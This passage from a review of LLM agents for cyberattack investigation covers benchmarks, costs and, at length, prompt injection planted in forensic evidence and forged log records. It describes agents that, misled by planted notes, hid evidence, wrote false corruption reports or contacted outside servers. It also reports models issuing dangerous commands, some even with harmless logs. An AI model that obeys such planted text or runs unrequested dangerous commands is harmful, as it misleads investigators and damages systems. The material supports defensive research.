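None of these results shows that the original alert was a false alarm, because the record behind an alert may be missing from the logs the agents can search. Wang and colleagues warn agents about this in their instructions, but another file given to the agents wrongly stated that all leads came from visible records. An agent that relied on that file could reasonably have dismissed a real lead after a search found nothing.

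The APTInvestBench report format separates supported actions from guesses. An action belongs in the main account only if records support it, even if it is labelled "likely". Plausible explanations go in a hypotheses field, and gaps go in an uncertainties field. An agent can therefore report that it found no supported actions without concluding that no attack took place.

In this format, the rename in e6 and the connection in e7 would be supported actions, "python.exe ran domains.py" would be a hypothesis, and the missing read would be an uncertainty. A useful report would also list the sources the agent couldn't reach, so an analyst could continue from there. If the case remains open, the analyst should save the surviving logs immediately, before they expire too.

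## Records written or altered by the attacker

A log of an attack contains text that the attacker wrote. In the example log, the attacker probably chose the names notes.md and domains.py and the command line in e7, and the logging software copied them unchanged. An agent that reads these fields is reading the attacker's text, and the same can be true when it opens documents on the affected computer.

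An attacker who can write or alter records poses two threats. The first is prompt injection, in which the model obeys text in the evidence as if it were an instruction. Every record involved may be genuine, so confirming that a file with a certain name exists does not reveal the injection. The second is a false record, which lets a claim about something that never happened pass the record check. In that case, the model may work as its designers intended and still report something untrue.

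### Planted text in forensic evidence

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, studied the first threat on seized computers, where a suspect may have prepared the disk in the expectation that a language model would examine it. They sort interference with evidence into five techniques:

- destruction, which removes evidence before anyone examines it
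- hiding, which keeps a reader from finding it
- obstruction, which keeps a reader from processing all of it
- modification, which makes the evidence say something false
- injection, which makes a reader act on the attacker's behalf

A "reader" can be a fixed program, a human examiner or a language model, and the same planted text can count as a different technique depending on which one reads it. For example, a person would check a note saying that a file is irrelevant, but a model may treat the note as an instruction to skip the file. The first four techniques predate language models, although each can now take new forms.

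Breitinger and colleagues then built disk images with invented evidence and planted notes. They connected Autopsy, a forensic program, to Gemma 4 12B, a small model running on the examiner's own computer.

| Demonstration | Outcome | What the agent was able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images | It reported that no pictures were classified as rhinos, although two were | Read the case |
| False integrity error | It wrote a file on the examiner's computer stating that the disk image was corrupted and unreliable | Read the case and write files |
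| Outbound request | It contacted an outside server, which could have alerted the suspect | Read the case and use the network |

In the third demonstration, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that the note was an attack, but the model still made the request. A defence that depended on the model recognising a possible attack would therefore have failed.

Each result comes from a single run, so none gives a success rate. In wider testing, all three attacks also worked on a larger Gemma model, and one or two worked on each of three models from other developers. Larger models complied less often. Many attempts failed because the agent never opened the planted file. False statements don't always work either. Breitinger and colleagues cite a study by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of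 eight code-reviewing models.

An attacker can fit less text into a provenance log than onto a disk, because the log mostly contains names and command lines instead of whole documents. But an agent that searches the log receives the text in every row its query returns, so the attacker doesn't need the agent to open a particular file.

### Why human review may not catch it

Breitinger and colleagues argue that human review is a weaker safeguard than people assume, because the three kinds of reader don't perceive the same evidence, a problem they call a perception gap. A model may read text that the examiner never sees, because the usual viewer doesn't display it or there is too much material to go through. In the image demonstration, the examiner could have looked at the photographs but the model could not, because the connection to Autopsy passed it only text. The model therefore had nothing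 to compare with the note. People also tend to check an automated result less carefully than their own work.

The researchers didn't test any examiners, so nobody knows how often a reviewer would miss such an attack. In the image case, the model's answer mentioned the planted note, and anyone who opened the pictures would have seen the mistake. An analyst reviewing a provenance investigation could similarly open the rows the agent cites, but that wouldn't help much if planted text had made the agent leave a row out.

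### Forged records in the HunterAgent tests

Zhao and colleagues tested the second threat on HunterAgent, whose verifier marks a step as verified when it matches a surviving record. To the OpTC data, they added forged network records designed to fool the verifier, equal in number to 5% of a computer's network records for the day. In a combined test, they also dropped 30% of the records of new processes from one source.

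| Test | Paths with an impossible step | Reported edges that were correct | Attack edges found | Investigations that exhausted the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forged records | 7.0% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
| Forged network records | 14.6% | 81.7% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| Dropped process records | 11.3% | 84.5% | 65.7% | 41.0% |
| Both | 18.4% | 76.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |

Forged records roughly doubled the share of paths with an impossible step and nearly doubled the share of reported edges that were wrong, from 9.6% to 18.3%. The increase in wrong edges matters more, because a competent forger would describe events that could have happened, and counting impossible steps does not detect those.

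Forgery is harder to contain than missing evidence, as the budget column shows. Guesses about missing records use up HunterAgent's budget, but a step that matches a forged record uses none of it. The agent therefore carries on and puts the step in the verified layer of its report, which an analyst has the least reason to question.

Zhao and colleagues point out that even 18.4% is far below the tool-using agent's 61.5%, but they didn't give that agent forged records. They also say that checks across several sources reduced the attack's effect, but the published rule doesn't require such checks. It accepts a step if one record matches.

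### What the systems take for granted

Most provenance research assumes that the logging system is trustworthy, and so does research on investigation agents. For ProvSEEK, Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu trust the operating system, the auditing software and the stored log, and they exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider. Trusting the logging system is reasonable when a fixed program reads the log, because the program can't follow instructions written in a file name. A language model might follow them, so using one also requires the assumption that the log contains no prompt injection.

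ProvSEEK has a safety agent that is supposed to detect and neutralise input designed to subvert the investigation, but Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu left testing its resistance for future work. Since the safety agent is also a language model, text that misleads the investigator might mislead it too. Attackers could also mislead ProvSEEK through the threat reports it uses. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* that attackers can contaminate outside sources of threat data.

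Zheng and colleagues make similar assumptions for ANCHOR. They trust the recording software and the operating system, and assume that nobody manipulates the "LLM service". It isn't clear whether this covers only the service or also hostile text in the logs, but their experiments test neither kind of manipulation. If planted text led to a false finding that ANCHOR rated highly suspicious, the case memory would carry that finding into later judgments.

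HunterAgent assumes less, because it needs only one relevant source outside the attacker's control. For their own dataset, Zhao and colleagues say that source is a recorder outside the virtual machines. But they also say that no tested system had access to this recorder, which they used to produce the attack labels. These two claims contradict each other, and if HunterAgent did use the recorder, its score on that dataset would be too high. The forgery tests used OpTC, so this problem doesn't affect them.

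### Prompts and filters

The easiest defence to add is an instruction telling the model that log text is untrusted. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, using synthetic security logs. Each test included 120 malicious records with planted text. An attack succeeded if the model labelled the record benign, wrote a summary that hid or played down the attack, or advised against acting on it. The table shows average success rates across four types of planted text.

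| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommended actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Marking plus a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Marking plus a fixed set of possible outputs | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

The fixed outputs did best on average but not on labels. One type of planted text succeeded 15% of the time against marking alone and 33% of the time against marking with fixed outputs. Planted text can still mislead a model before it answers, even when its possible answers are limited.

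Summarising was the task most vulnerable to injected text, which is a problem for agents that mainly produce written accounts. One type of injected text succeeded in 96% of summaries without a defence and 38% with fixed outputs. Almost none of the misleading summaries explicitly labelled the activity benign, so software that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all of them. The best-known type of injection never changed a label, so a security test that tried only that type would have found no problem with labelling.

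Filters that scan text before the model reads it did worse in a test of agents that debug cloud systems. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 texts in realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside the logs.

Gazani and colleagues compared a pattern filter with a language model that checks each alert for planted instructions. The filter stopped 3 of 20 attacks and the model stopped 18. With only 20 attacks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Gazani and colleagues don't report how many harmless alerts the model blocked, which would matter a great deal to a security centre with hundreds of alerts a day.

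All of these defences look for instructions, so they have little to detect in a false statement that contains none. A forged record may contain no suspicious text.

### Defences outside the model

Other defences limit what hostile text or records can do, even when the model fails to recognise them.

| Defence | Effect on text the model may obey | Effect on false records |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logging | None | Reveals changes to stored records |
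| Independent sources | Can contradict a false statement | Can expose a forgery in one source |
| Typed fields | Leave no room for sentences | Reject only values of the wrong form |
| Read-only tools | Prevent changes to files and systems | None |
| No outbound network access | Prevents contact with outside servers | None |
| Checks by code that ignores free text | Text can't influence the check | Accept a forgery with matching values |

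Tamper-evident logging typically stores a code calculated from each record and the one before it, so if someone changes a record later, the codes no longer match. It can't detect a record that was already misleading when the software wrote it. The attacker in Pandey and Bhujang's tests couldn't alter stored logs, so tamper-evident logging would not have changed their results.

**Independent sources** are the main defense against forged records. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer systems, recommends independent measurements and checks for consistency between sources. In the example, a firewall's log could confirm the connection in e7 but would have no record of the rename in e6.

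A verifier could require two sources to agree before marking a step as verified, but this would reject more true steps. If two sources each independently record 70% of events, 91% of events appear in at least one source, but only 49% appear in both. Showing the analyst how many independent sources support each step would be better than discarding every step supported by only one.

A model can also detect planted text by comparing it with other evidence. When Breitinger and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B access to the photographs, it flagged that the note contradicted the images. The same access did not protect the other model they tested.

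**Typed fields** restrict what a value can contain. An IP address field, unlike a command line, can't hold a sentence. ProvSEEK's fixed format for search requests keeps planted text from becoming a database command, but the format still includes a free-text label.

In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) describe an agent that investigates visits to decoy files and separates fields generated by the cloud provider from text supplied by the visitor. Their software groups events into sessions using only the provider's fields. They say it should also shorten and mark the visitor's text and keep it away from the code that links sessions, but they haven't built that part and state that their prototype remains exposed.

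Removing the visitor's text altogether works in some settings. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, found that outsiders with no special access could mislead agents that repair computer systems, even when logs were strictly formatted. Their defence, AIOpsShield, removes untrusted content from the data and reportedly blocks the attacks without making the agents less capable. They explain that ordinary repair work depends little on users' text.

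In attack investigation, the attacker's text is often the evidence. Deleting the command line from e7 would remove the only clue that leads to domains.py. Software could instead extract the file name and match it to e6 without showing the model the command line. But then the model could not judge what the name or the rest of the command suggests, which is much of the reason for using a model.

Read-only tools limit the damage a model can do if it follows an attacker's planted instructions. Shah tested eight models that could issue commands, which the test software intercepted. When their instructions allowed them to fix problems, the models issued the planted command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When their instructions were only to investigate and report, seven issued it in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. Removing the ability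 to run commands would keep the planted command from running with any of the eight.

Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from issuing dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 trials. It issued none in 50 trials with harmless logs. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of its trials with harmless logs, so attacks don't explain all of its dangerous commands.

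Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker version of the same protection. The software that Breitinger and colleagues used requires approval for every tool call by default, but the user can allow all calls with one click.

Blocking outbound network access would have stopped their third demonstration. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the agent needs to connect to them, and the firewall should allow only that connection. Neither this restriction nor read-only access protects the agent's conclusions. The image demonstration succeeded with read-only tools and didn't need the network.

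**Checks by ordinary code** are useful wherever a rule can be exact. HunterAgent's verifier compares identifiers and times, so text in a log can't make it accept a mismatch. Gazani and colleagues use a language model to confirm that each response names one of four permitted actions, but ordinary software could do this without the risk of being manipulated by such text. Checking the name wouldn't be enough, because one of the permitted actions is to delete a file. The code would also have to check which file, or leave that decision to a person. Shah proposes a similar rule for commands, in which software allows reading, requires approval for changes and blocks the most dangerous commands.

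## How well complete investigations perform

Most measurements so far cover one part of an agent, such as its queries or its checks against the records. Researchers also test whole investigations, from the first lead to the final report, but the scores are hard to compare because each test uses a different definition of success.

### What the tests count

In the mistaken theft report about the example log, someone downloads Revit.zip from 203.0.113.7, backup.exe collects it, and python.exe sends it out. The report includes three of the real attack's six events (e1, e2 and e7) and the harmless e5. Suppose the attack labels list five indicators of compromise: the two outside addresses, Revit.zip, notes.md and domains.py. The report names three of these and wrongly adds backup.exe.

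| What the test counts | Where researchers use it | Result for the theft report |
|---|---|---|
| The point of entry | SherAgent | Correct |
| Indicators of compromise | ProvSEEK | 3 of the 4 named are right, and 3 of 5 found |
| Attack events | Minos | 3 of the 4 reported are right, and 3 of 6 found |
| Correct steps before the first mistake | CyberClear | 2 of 6 |

Similar percentages can measure different things. On its designers' own dataset, 91% of the edges HunterAgent reported belonged to the attack, while SherAgent found the point of entry for 92% of alerts. ANCHOR found 54 of 84 indicators, but this count does not penalize it for flagging harmless programs.

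The agents also start with different information. HunterAgent receives both ends of the path it has to reconstruct. SherAgent starts from an alert, and ProvSEEK from a question or an indicator. The agents tested on CyberClear get only the logs and have to work out what was suspicious.

### ProvSEEK on the DARPA data

Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu compared the indicators in ProvSEEK's final summaries with labels that Jiang and colleagues made by hand for six DARPA datasets. These labels mark few nodes, so a system can't score well by flagging everything near the attack. In the table, precision is the share of reported indicators that were correct, recall is the share of labelled indicators that the system found, and F1 combines the two.

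| Dataset | ProvSEEK precision | ProvSEEK recall | ProvSEEK F1 | Simpler agent F1 | ORTHRUS precision | ORTHRUS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| E5 CADETS | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| E3 THEIA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| E5 THEIA | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| E3 ClearScope | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
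| E5 ClearScope | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The abstract reports 22% higher precision and 29% higher recall than both the simpler agent and existing detectors. These numbers match the average percentage-point gaps to the simpler agent, and the relative gains over that agent are about 41% and 53%. The abstract's numbers don't fit the comparison with ORTHRUS, whose recall was 65 points lower on average.

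ORTHRUS had higher precision than ProvSEEK on both THEIA datasets, although it found much less of the attack. A team with time to follow up only a few leads might reasonably prefer ORTHRUS on those datasets. The comparison is also uneven, because ProvSEEK can search threat reports for names to look up, while ORTHRUS uses only the log.

The biggest open question about the results is what those threat reports contained. To test lead extraction separately, Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu generated questions and answers from DARPA's own reports on E3 and E5. Plain retrieval, without ProvSEEK's other tools, found 52% to 69% of the information needed for the answers. That would be hard to explain unless the searchable collection included DARPA's reports or something close to them.

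Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu don't specify which reports ProvSEEK could search in the detection test. If those reports included DARPA's, the agent could look up many of the names it was supposed to discover. The record check would not catch this, because the leaked names are in the log. The simpler agent may have had the same reports. In that case, the gap between the two agents would still be informative, but both scores would be too high. A fair test would leave out every report on the attack under investigation. Zhao and colleagues took a similar precaution when they removed related attacks from HunterAgent's pattern library.

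None of the experiments measured the effect of the record check on its own, but changing the model had a clear effect. The E3 scores in the table are for GPT-5-auto. With GPT-4o, ProvSEEK's precision on THEIA fell from 0.65 to 0.50, below the simpler agent's 0.59. Both models had the same checking tools, so the tools did not make up for the weaker model.

In the lead-extraction test, ProvSEEK's reported gains of 34%, 34% and 30% are again percentage points, measured against plain retrieval. A slightly better baseline, which retrieved only the right type of entity, closed about a third of the gap in precision and more than half of the gap in recall. This baseline's faithfulness score on ClearScope from E5 appears only as the placeholder "0.xx". The text of the August 2025 paper also reports higher recall on THEIA for GPT-5-auto than for GPT-5-thinking, but its table shows 0.77 and 0.80 respectively.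 Neither error affects the main scores, but the paper gives one score per dataset with no repeat runs, so readers can't tell how stable those scores are.

### SherAgent on selected cases

Li and colleagues tested SherAgent on 175 alerts that an investigator could trace from the available logs. Across three runs, SherAgent found the right point of entry 92.2% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the operations centre's older agent.

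| System | 125 cases with gaps in the log | 50 cases with complete logs | All 175 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SherAgent | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| Older agent | 55% | 77% | 61% |
| DepImpact | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| OCR-APT | 21% | 26% | 22% |
| ATLAS | 7% | 44% | 18% |

DepImpact got a perfect score on complete logs largely because the three non-LLM tools were scored leniently. Li and colleagues' counts imply that DepImpact also named at least one wrong point of entry in 41 of those 50 cases, so an analyst would still have to pick out the right one.

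The overall scores depend on the mix of cases. Gaps in the log occurred in 71% of the test cases but only 11.4% of the centre's real cases. If the test cases had matched the real mix, SherAgent would have scored about 98% and the older agent about 74%, a lead of 23 percentage points instead of 31. The weighted figures still leave out alerts that nobody could trace, which Li and colleagues tested separately.

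The agent's procedure affected success more than the choice of model. SherAgent's success rate ranged from 85.1% to 92.2% across four models, and even its lowest rate was well above the older agent's highest. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3.1 in both agents.

### SherAgent in live use

SherAgent has also investigated 53,849 alerts in live use at the operations centre. Staff check ten results a day by hand, and in 980 checks they found more than 96% correct. Few published results for investigation agents come from conditions this close to routine work.

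The 96% could still overestimate the success rate across all alerts. The rate dropped on days when attackers repeatedly set off the same alerts after the earliest records had expired. Staff checked ten results each day, however many alerts there were, so the average gives too little weight to the busiest days. The checkers also regularly used SherAgent's reports, and someone who has just read a convincing account may be slower to notice that it is wrong. Li and colleagues don't describe any checks in which analysts investigated the alert before seeing the agent's answer.

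In the conclusion of the SherAgent paper, SherAgent leads the older agent by 34.9 points and the best academic tool by 67.5, but in the abstract the leads are 31.1 and 63.7. The conclusion subtracts the other systems' scores on the 175 selected cases from SherAgent's 96% in live use. Those scores come from two different sets of alerts, so the abstract's numbers are the ones to use.

Ten practitioners who carry out the daily checks at the centre also answered a questionnaire. They rated the reports 4.3 out of 5 on average for accuracy and clarity, and half reported saving more than 10 minutes per case. The paper's introduction gives the saving as about 10 to 20 minutes, which is too generous because the other half reported less.

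### ExCyTIn-Bench

Results from one company's private logs are hard for other researchers to reproduce. Public benchmarks solve this problem, although they usually rely on simulated attacks. For ExCyTIn-Bench, Wu and colleagues simulated eight attacks, each modelled on a real one, against Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agent has to answer questions by writing SQL queries against a database of 57 log tables.

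The questions come from a graph that links each alert to the accounts, files, addresses and other entities it mentions. Software picks two alerts from the same attack, and a language model writes a question that describes the first alert and asks for an entity connected to the second. The agent has to find a route between the two alerts to answer it. This method produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test set.

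A correct answer scores 1. If the answer is wrong, the agent gets partial credit for any intermediate findings it mentions. The last finding before the answer is worth 0.4, and each earlier finding is worth 0.4 times the one after it. Suppose the route in the example log ran from domains.py to Revit.zip to 203.0.113.7. An agent that gave the wrong address but mentioned both files would score 0.56, with 0.4 for Revit.zip and 0.16 for domains.py. An average of 0.606 therefore doesn't mean the agent answered 60.6% of the questions correctly.

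That 0.606, the best result in the 2026 version of the paper, came from Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, o3 scored 0.456 and GPT-4o scored 0.293. The best score was about twice GPT-4o's, so newer models may well do much better, and 0.606 is best read as a historical result. Difficulty also varied a lot between attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on a case of email fraud and 0.491 on an intrusion that spread through a company's network.

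The benchmark is easier than searching raw records in one respect, because every step of each attack appears in the tables of security alerts and incidents. An agent may be able to follow one alert to the next without discovering anything the monitoring software missed. An agent also gets full credit for a correct answer regardless of how it reached that answer, so the score doesn't distinguish supported findings from correct guesses.

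### DiagChain and the order of events

In *DiagChain*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can reconstruct an attack step by step and cite the records behind each step. They built 69 cases by making three versions of each of 23 attacks or parts of attacks. The clean version contains the core evidence, the noisy version adds some ordinary activity, and the raw version contains a wider slice of the log. Eight of the 23 are the ExCyTIn-Bench attacks, which supply about two thirds of the 849 steps.

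For each step, the scoring software looks for the first thing that went wrong:

- The agent never retrieved any record of the step.
- It retrieved a record but didn't cite it.
- It cited only some of the relevant records it had retrieved.
- It cited them all but put the step in the wrong order relative to another.

In the best of six model configurations, only 39.6% of the steps passed all four tests, even though DiagChain already checks the agent's citations. Before accepting a final answer, its software deletes citations of records that the agent never retrieved and drops any step left without a citation.

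The check never adds or reorders steps, so it can't repair most of these failures. Smaller models often retrieved the right records but left them out of their steps. Llama 4 Scout, for example, retrieved 72% of the relevant evidence on average but cited only 34%. Larger models made better use of what they found and failed more often on the order of events.

In one run on the clean version of the email-fraud attack, GPT-5.5 retrieved all nine relevant records in its first search and cited each exactly once. Its only scored mistake was to place a password-guessing attack third instead of fifth, before two suspicious sign-ins. That put 2 of the 36 possible pairs of steps in the wrong order, and three of the nine steps failed as a result. The mistake may not be serious, since someone who signs in with a guessed password must have guessed it first. Liu and colleagues caution that their reference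 order is chronological and doesn't prove causation.

The scoring did not detect another mismatch in the same run. The reference describes the eighth step as financial fraud, while GPT-5.5 described it as the creation of a rule to hide emails. The step passed because the software compares only the cited records, not the descriptions. In that respect, 39.6% may be too high, because a step can pass even if the agent misunderstood what happened.

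Some reference steps are not fully supported by the records they cite. In an attack on GeoServer, a program that serves maps, two steps cite the same two records of a single web request. The first step says that the attacker sent a request containing a database command, and the second says that the server ran the command. The records show only the request. One of the researchers checked all 849 steps against the source logs and corrected none, but nobody independently repeated the review.

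Liu and colleagues also compared their full agent with a version that could only retrieve evidence, using GLM-5.2 on 12 cases. Besides retrieving evidence, the full agent keeps a running draft of the attack, reviews its own work and checks citations.

| Measure | Retrieval only | Full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for which it retrieved a record | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Pairs of steps in the right order | 76.4% | 94.3% |
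| Match between cited and reference records (F1) | 0.573 | 0.610 |
| Relevant evidence retrieved but not used | 30.6% | 5.4% |

The full agent was much better at using and ordering evidence, but the records it cited for each step were only slightly better. The extra parts were all switched on together, so the experiment doesn't show what the citation check contributed. More searching didn't solve the remaining problems. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 15 turns to 25, average token use rose from 93,000 to 130,000 and the agent retrieved more evidence, but the order of its steps became less reliable.

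Because the attacks are public, a model might have remembered them from its training data. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave five models a short anonymous description of each of 15 cases but no evidence, and none of them reconstructed anything that earned credit. The models did earn credit when given the evidence with its names and addresses replaced, which suggests that they needed the logs. However, an anonymous description also removes details that would help a model recognise a famous attack, so memory may still have helped in the main experiment.

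### CyberClear's strict score

CyberClear, from September 2026, has 450 cases, which average hundreds of thousands of characters of logs each. The agent gets no alert or other clue and has to produce a graph of the attack, with a timeline and the evidence for each step. The benchmark is easier than you would expect from the number of cases, since 318 contain only a single attack step. Of the other 132, only 10 are in the hardest group.

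For attacks with several steps, the strictest score depends mainly on how far the agent gets before its first mistake. If the attack has N steps and the first K are correct, the score is

S = K / N when K < N

S = 2N / (2N + U) when K = N

where U is the number of unsupported steps that the agent added after completing the chain. An agent that gets the first step of a six-step attack wrong scores 0, even if the other five are right. One that gets all six right and then invents two more scores 12/14, or 0.86.

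The best strict score was 0.65, from CyberProvenance, an agent system by the same researchers, using Qwen3.8-Max. This is an average over the multi-step cases, not the share of attacks it got completely right. AgentScope-V2, the strongest general-purpose agent system on the strict score, trailed CyberProvenance by 0.005 to 0.061, depending on the model. When order didn't matter, the best score was 0.77, from DyLAN, another general-purpose system. CyberProvenance was compared only with general-purpose systems, so the results don't show how ProvSEEK or SherAgent would have done.

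### Re-running the attack

In CyberProvenance, one agent reads the logs in pieces, collects evidence in a shared memory and drafts the graph, matching each step to a technique in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. A second agent checks the draft in an unusual way: it looks up a ready-made test of each technique and runs it on isolated virtual machines that keep their own logs. A third revises any step that fails to run or conflicts with the evidence, and the cycle repeats.

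A successful run shows only that a step is possible, so the theft report might well pass. On a test machine, backup.exe could read an archive and python.exe could send it to an outside address. A failed run isn't conclusive either, because the test machine may lack the software version the attacker exploited. The records a run leaves may be more useful. If an action reliably produces a certain record on the test machine but the original log has no such record, the agent has reason to doubt that the action took place, provided both machines log the same things.

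In the main example in *CyberClear*, a rival system's graph shows python3 starting stty, a program that changes terminal settings. The log shows that python3 started the command shell bash, which then started stty. CyberProvenance got this right, but looking up stty's recorded parent process would have been enough to correct the mistake. Re-running the step might have supported the wrong version, since python3 can start stty directly.

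Even so, removing this re-running check lowered CyberProvenance's strict score with GPT-5.6-Terra from 0.634 to 0.549. Removing the shared memory lowered it to 0.558, and removing the final revision lowered it only to 0.598. It's hard to see why removing the revision hurt less than removing the re-running, since the revision stage is where the system is supposed to use the re-run results to correct the graph.

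Language models also produced much of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted each attack from the attacker's logs and drafted its reference graph. GPT-4o compared each draft with the same logs and sent faulty ones back. Security experts then reviewed the graphs that passed. A third model, GLM-5.2, scored the agents' graphs against these references.

The scoring seems sound, because its results correlated strongly with those of two human experts (about 0.94 on all five measures). But a judge can agree with experts on how closely two graphs match even if the reference graph is wrong. The references also come from the attacker's logs, while the agent sees only the defender's. If an action left no trace there, an agent that reported only what the logs support would score lower than one that guessed the action correctly. The experts removed cases with too little evidence, which should reduce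 this problem. Wang and colleagues addressed it more directly in APTInvestBench by determining which actions the available records could support.

### What an investigation costs

The published costs cover different amounts of work, so they are only a rough guide.

| System | Unit of work | Model | Time | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SherAgent | One alert | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.1 minutes | 379,000 | $0.10 |
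| Older agent at the same centre | One alert | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.6 minutes | 560,000 | $0.16 |
| HunterAgent | One case | GPT-4o | 0.7 minutes | – | $0.19 |
| ProvSEEK | One query | GPT-5-auto | 14 to 17 minutes | 20,000 to 29,000 | – |
| ANCHOR | The whole CADETS dataset from E3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | 4.5 million | $0.67 |
| DiagChain's agent | One case | GLM-5.2 | – | 93,000 | – |

ProvSEEK used far fewer tokens than SherAgent but took about five times as long. Slow database searches could explain the longer time, but Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu don't break it down. ProvSEEK takes 14 to 17 minutes per query, which is no faster than an analyst, who needs 10 to 20 minutes for a whole alert. However, the analyst can do other work while ProvSEEK runs. Prices depend heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, SherAgent cost $0.13 and took about 6 minutes per alert.

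Only SherAgent and the older agent have results from live use. The DARPA data, the three benchmarks and the 14 attacks used to test Minos all come from exercises or simulations, in which somebody knew what the attacker had done.

In live use, 980 checks at ten a day represent about 98 days, so SherAgent handled roughly 550 alerts a day for about $55. An analyst would need 92 to 183 hours to investigate that many. If 4% of the results were wrong or incomplete, there would be about 22 such results a day, and the staff's ten random checks would usually find one or none of them. Checking every result would catch more of these errors but use up much of the time the agent saves.
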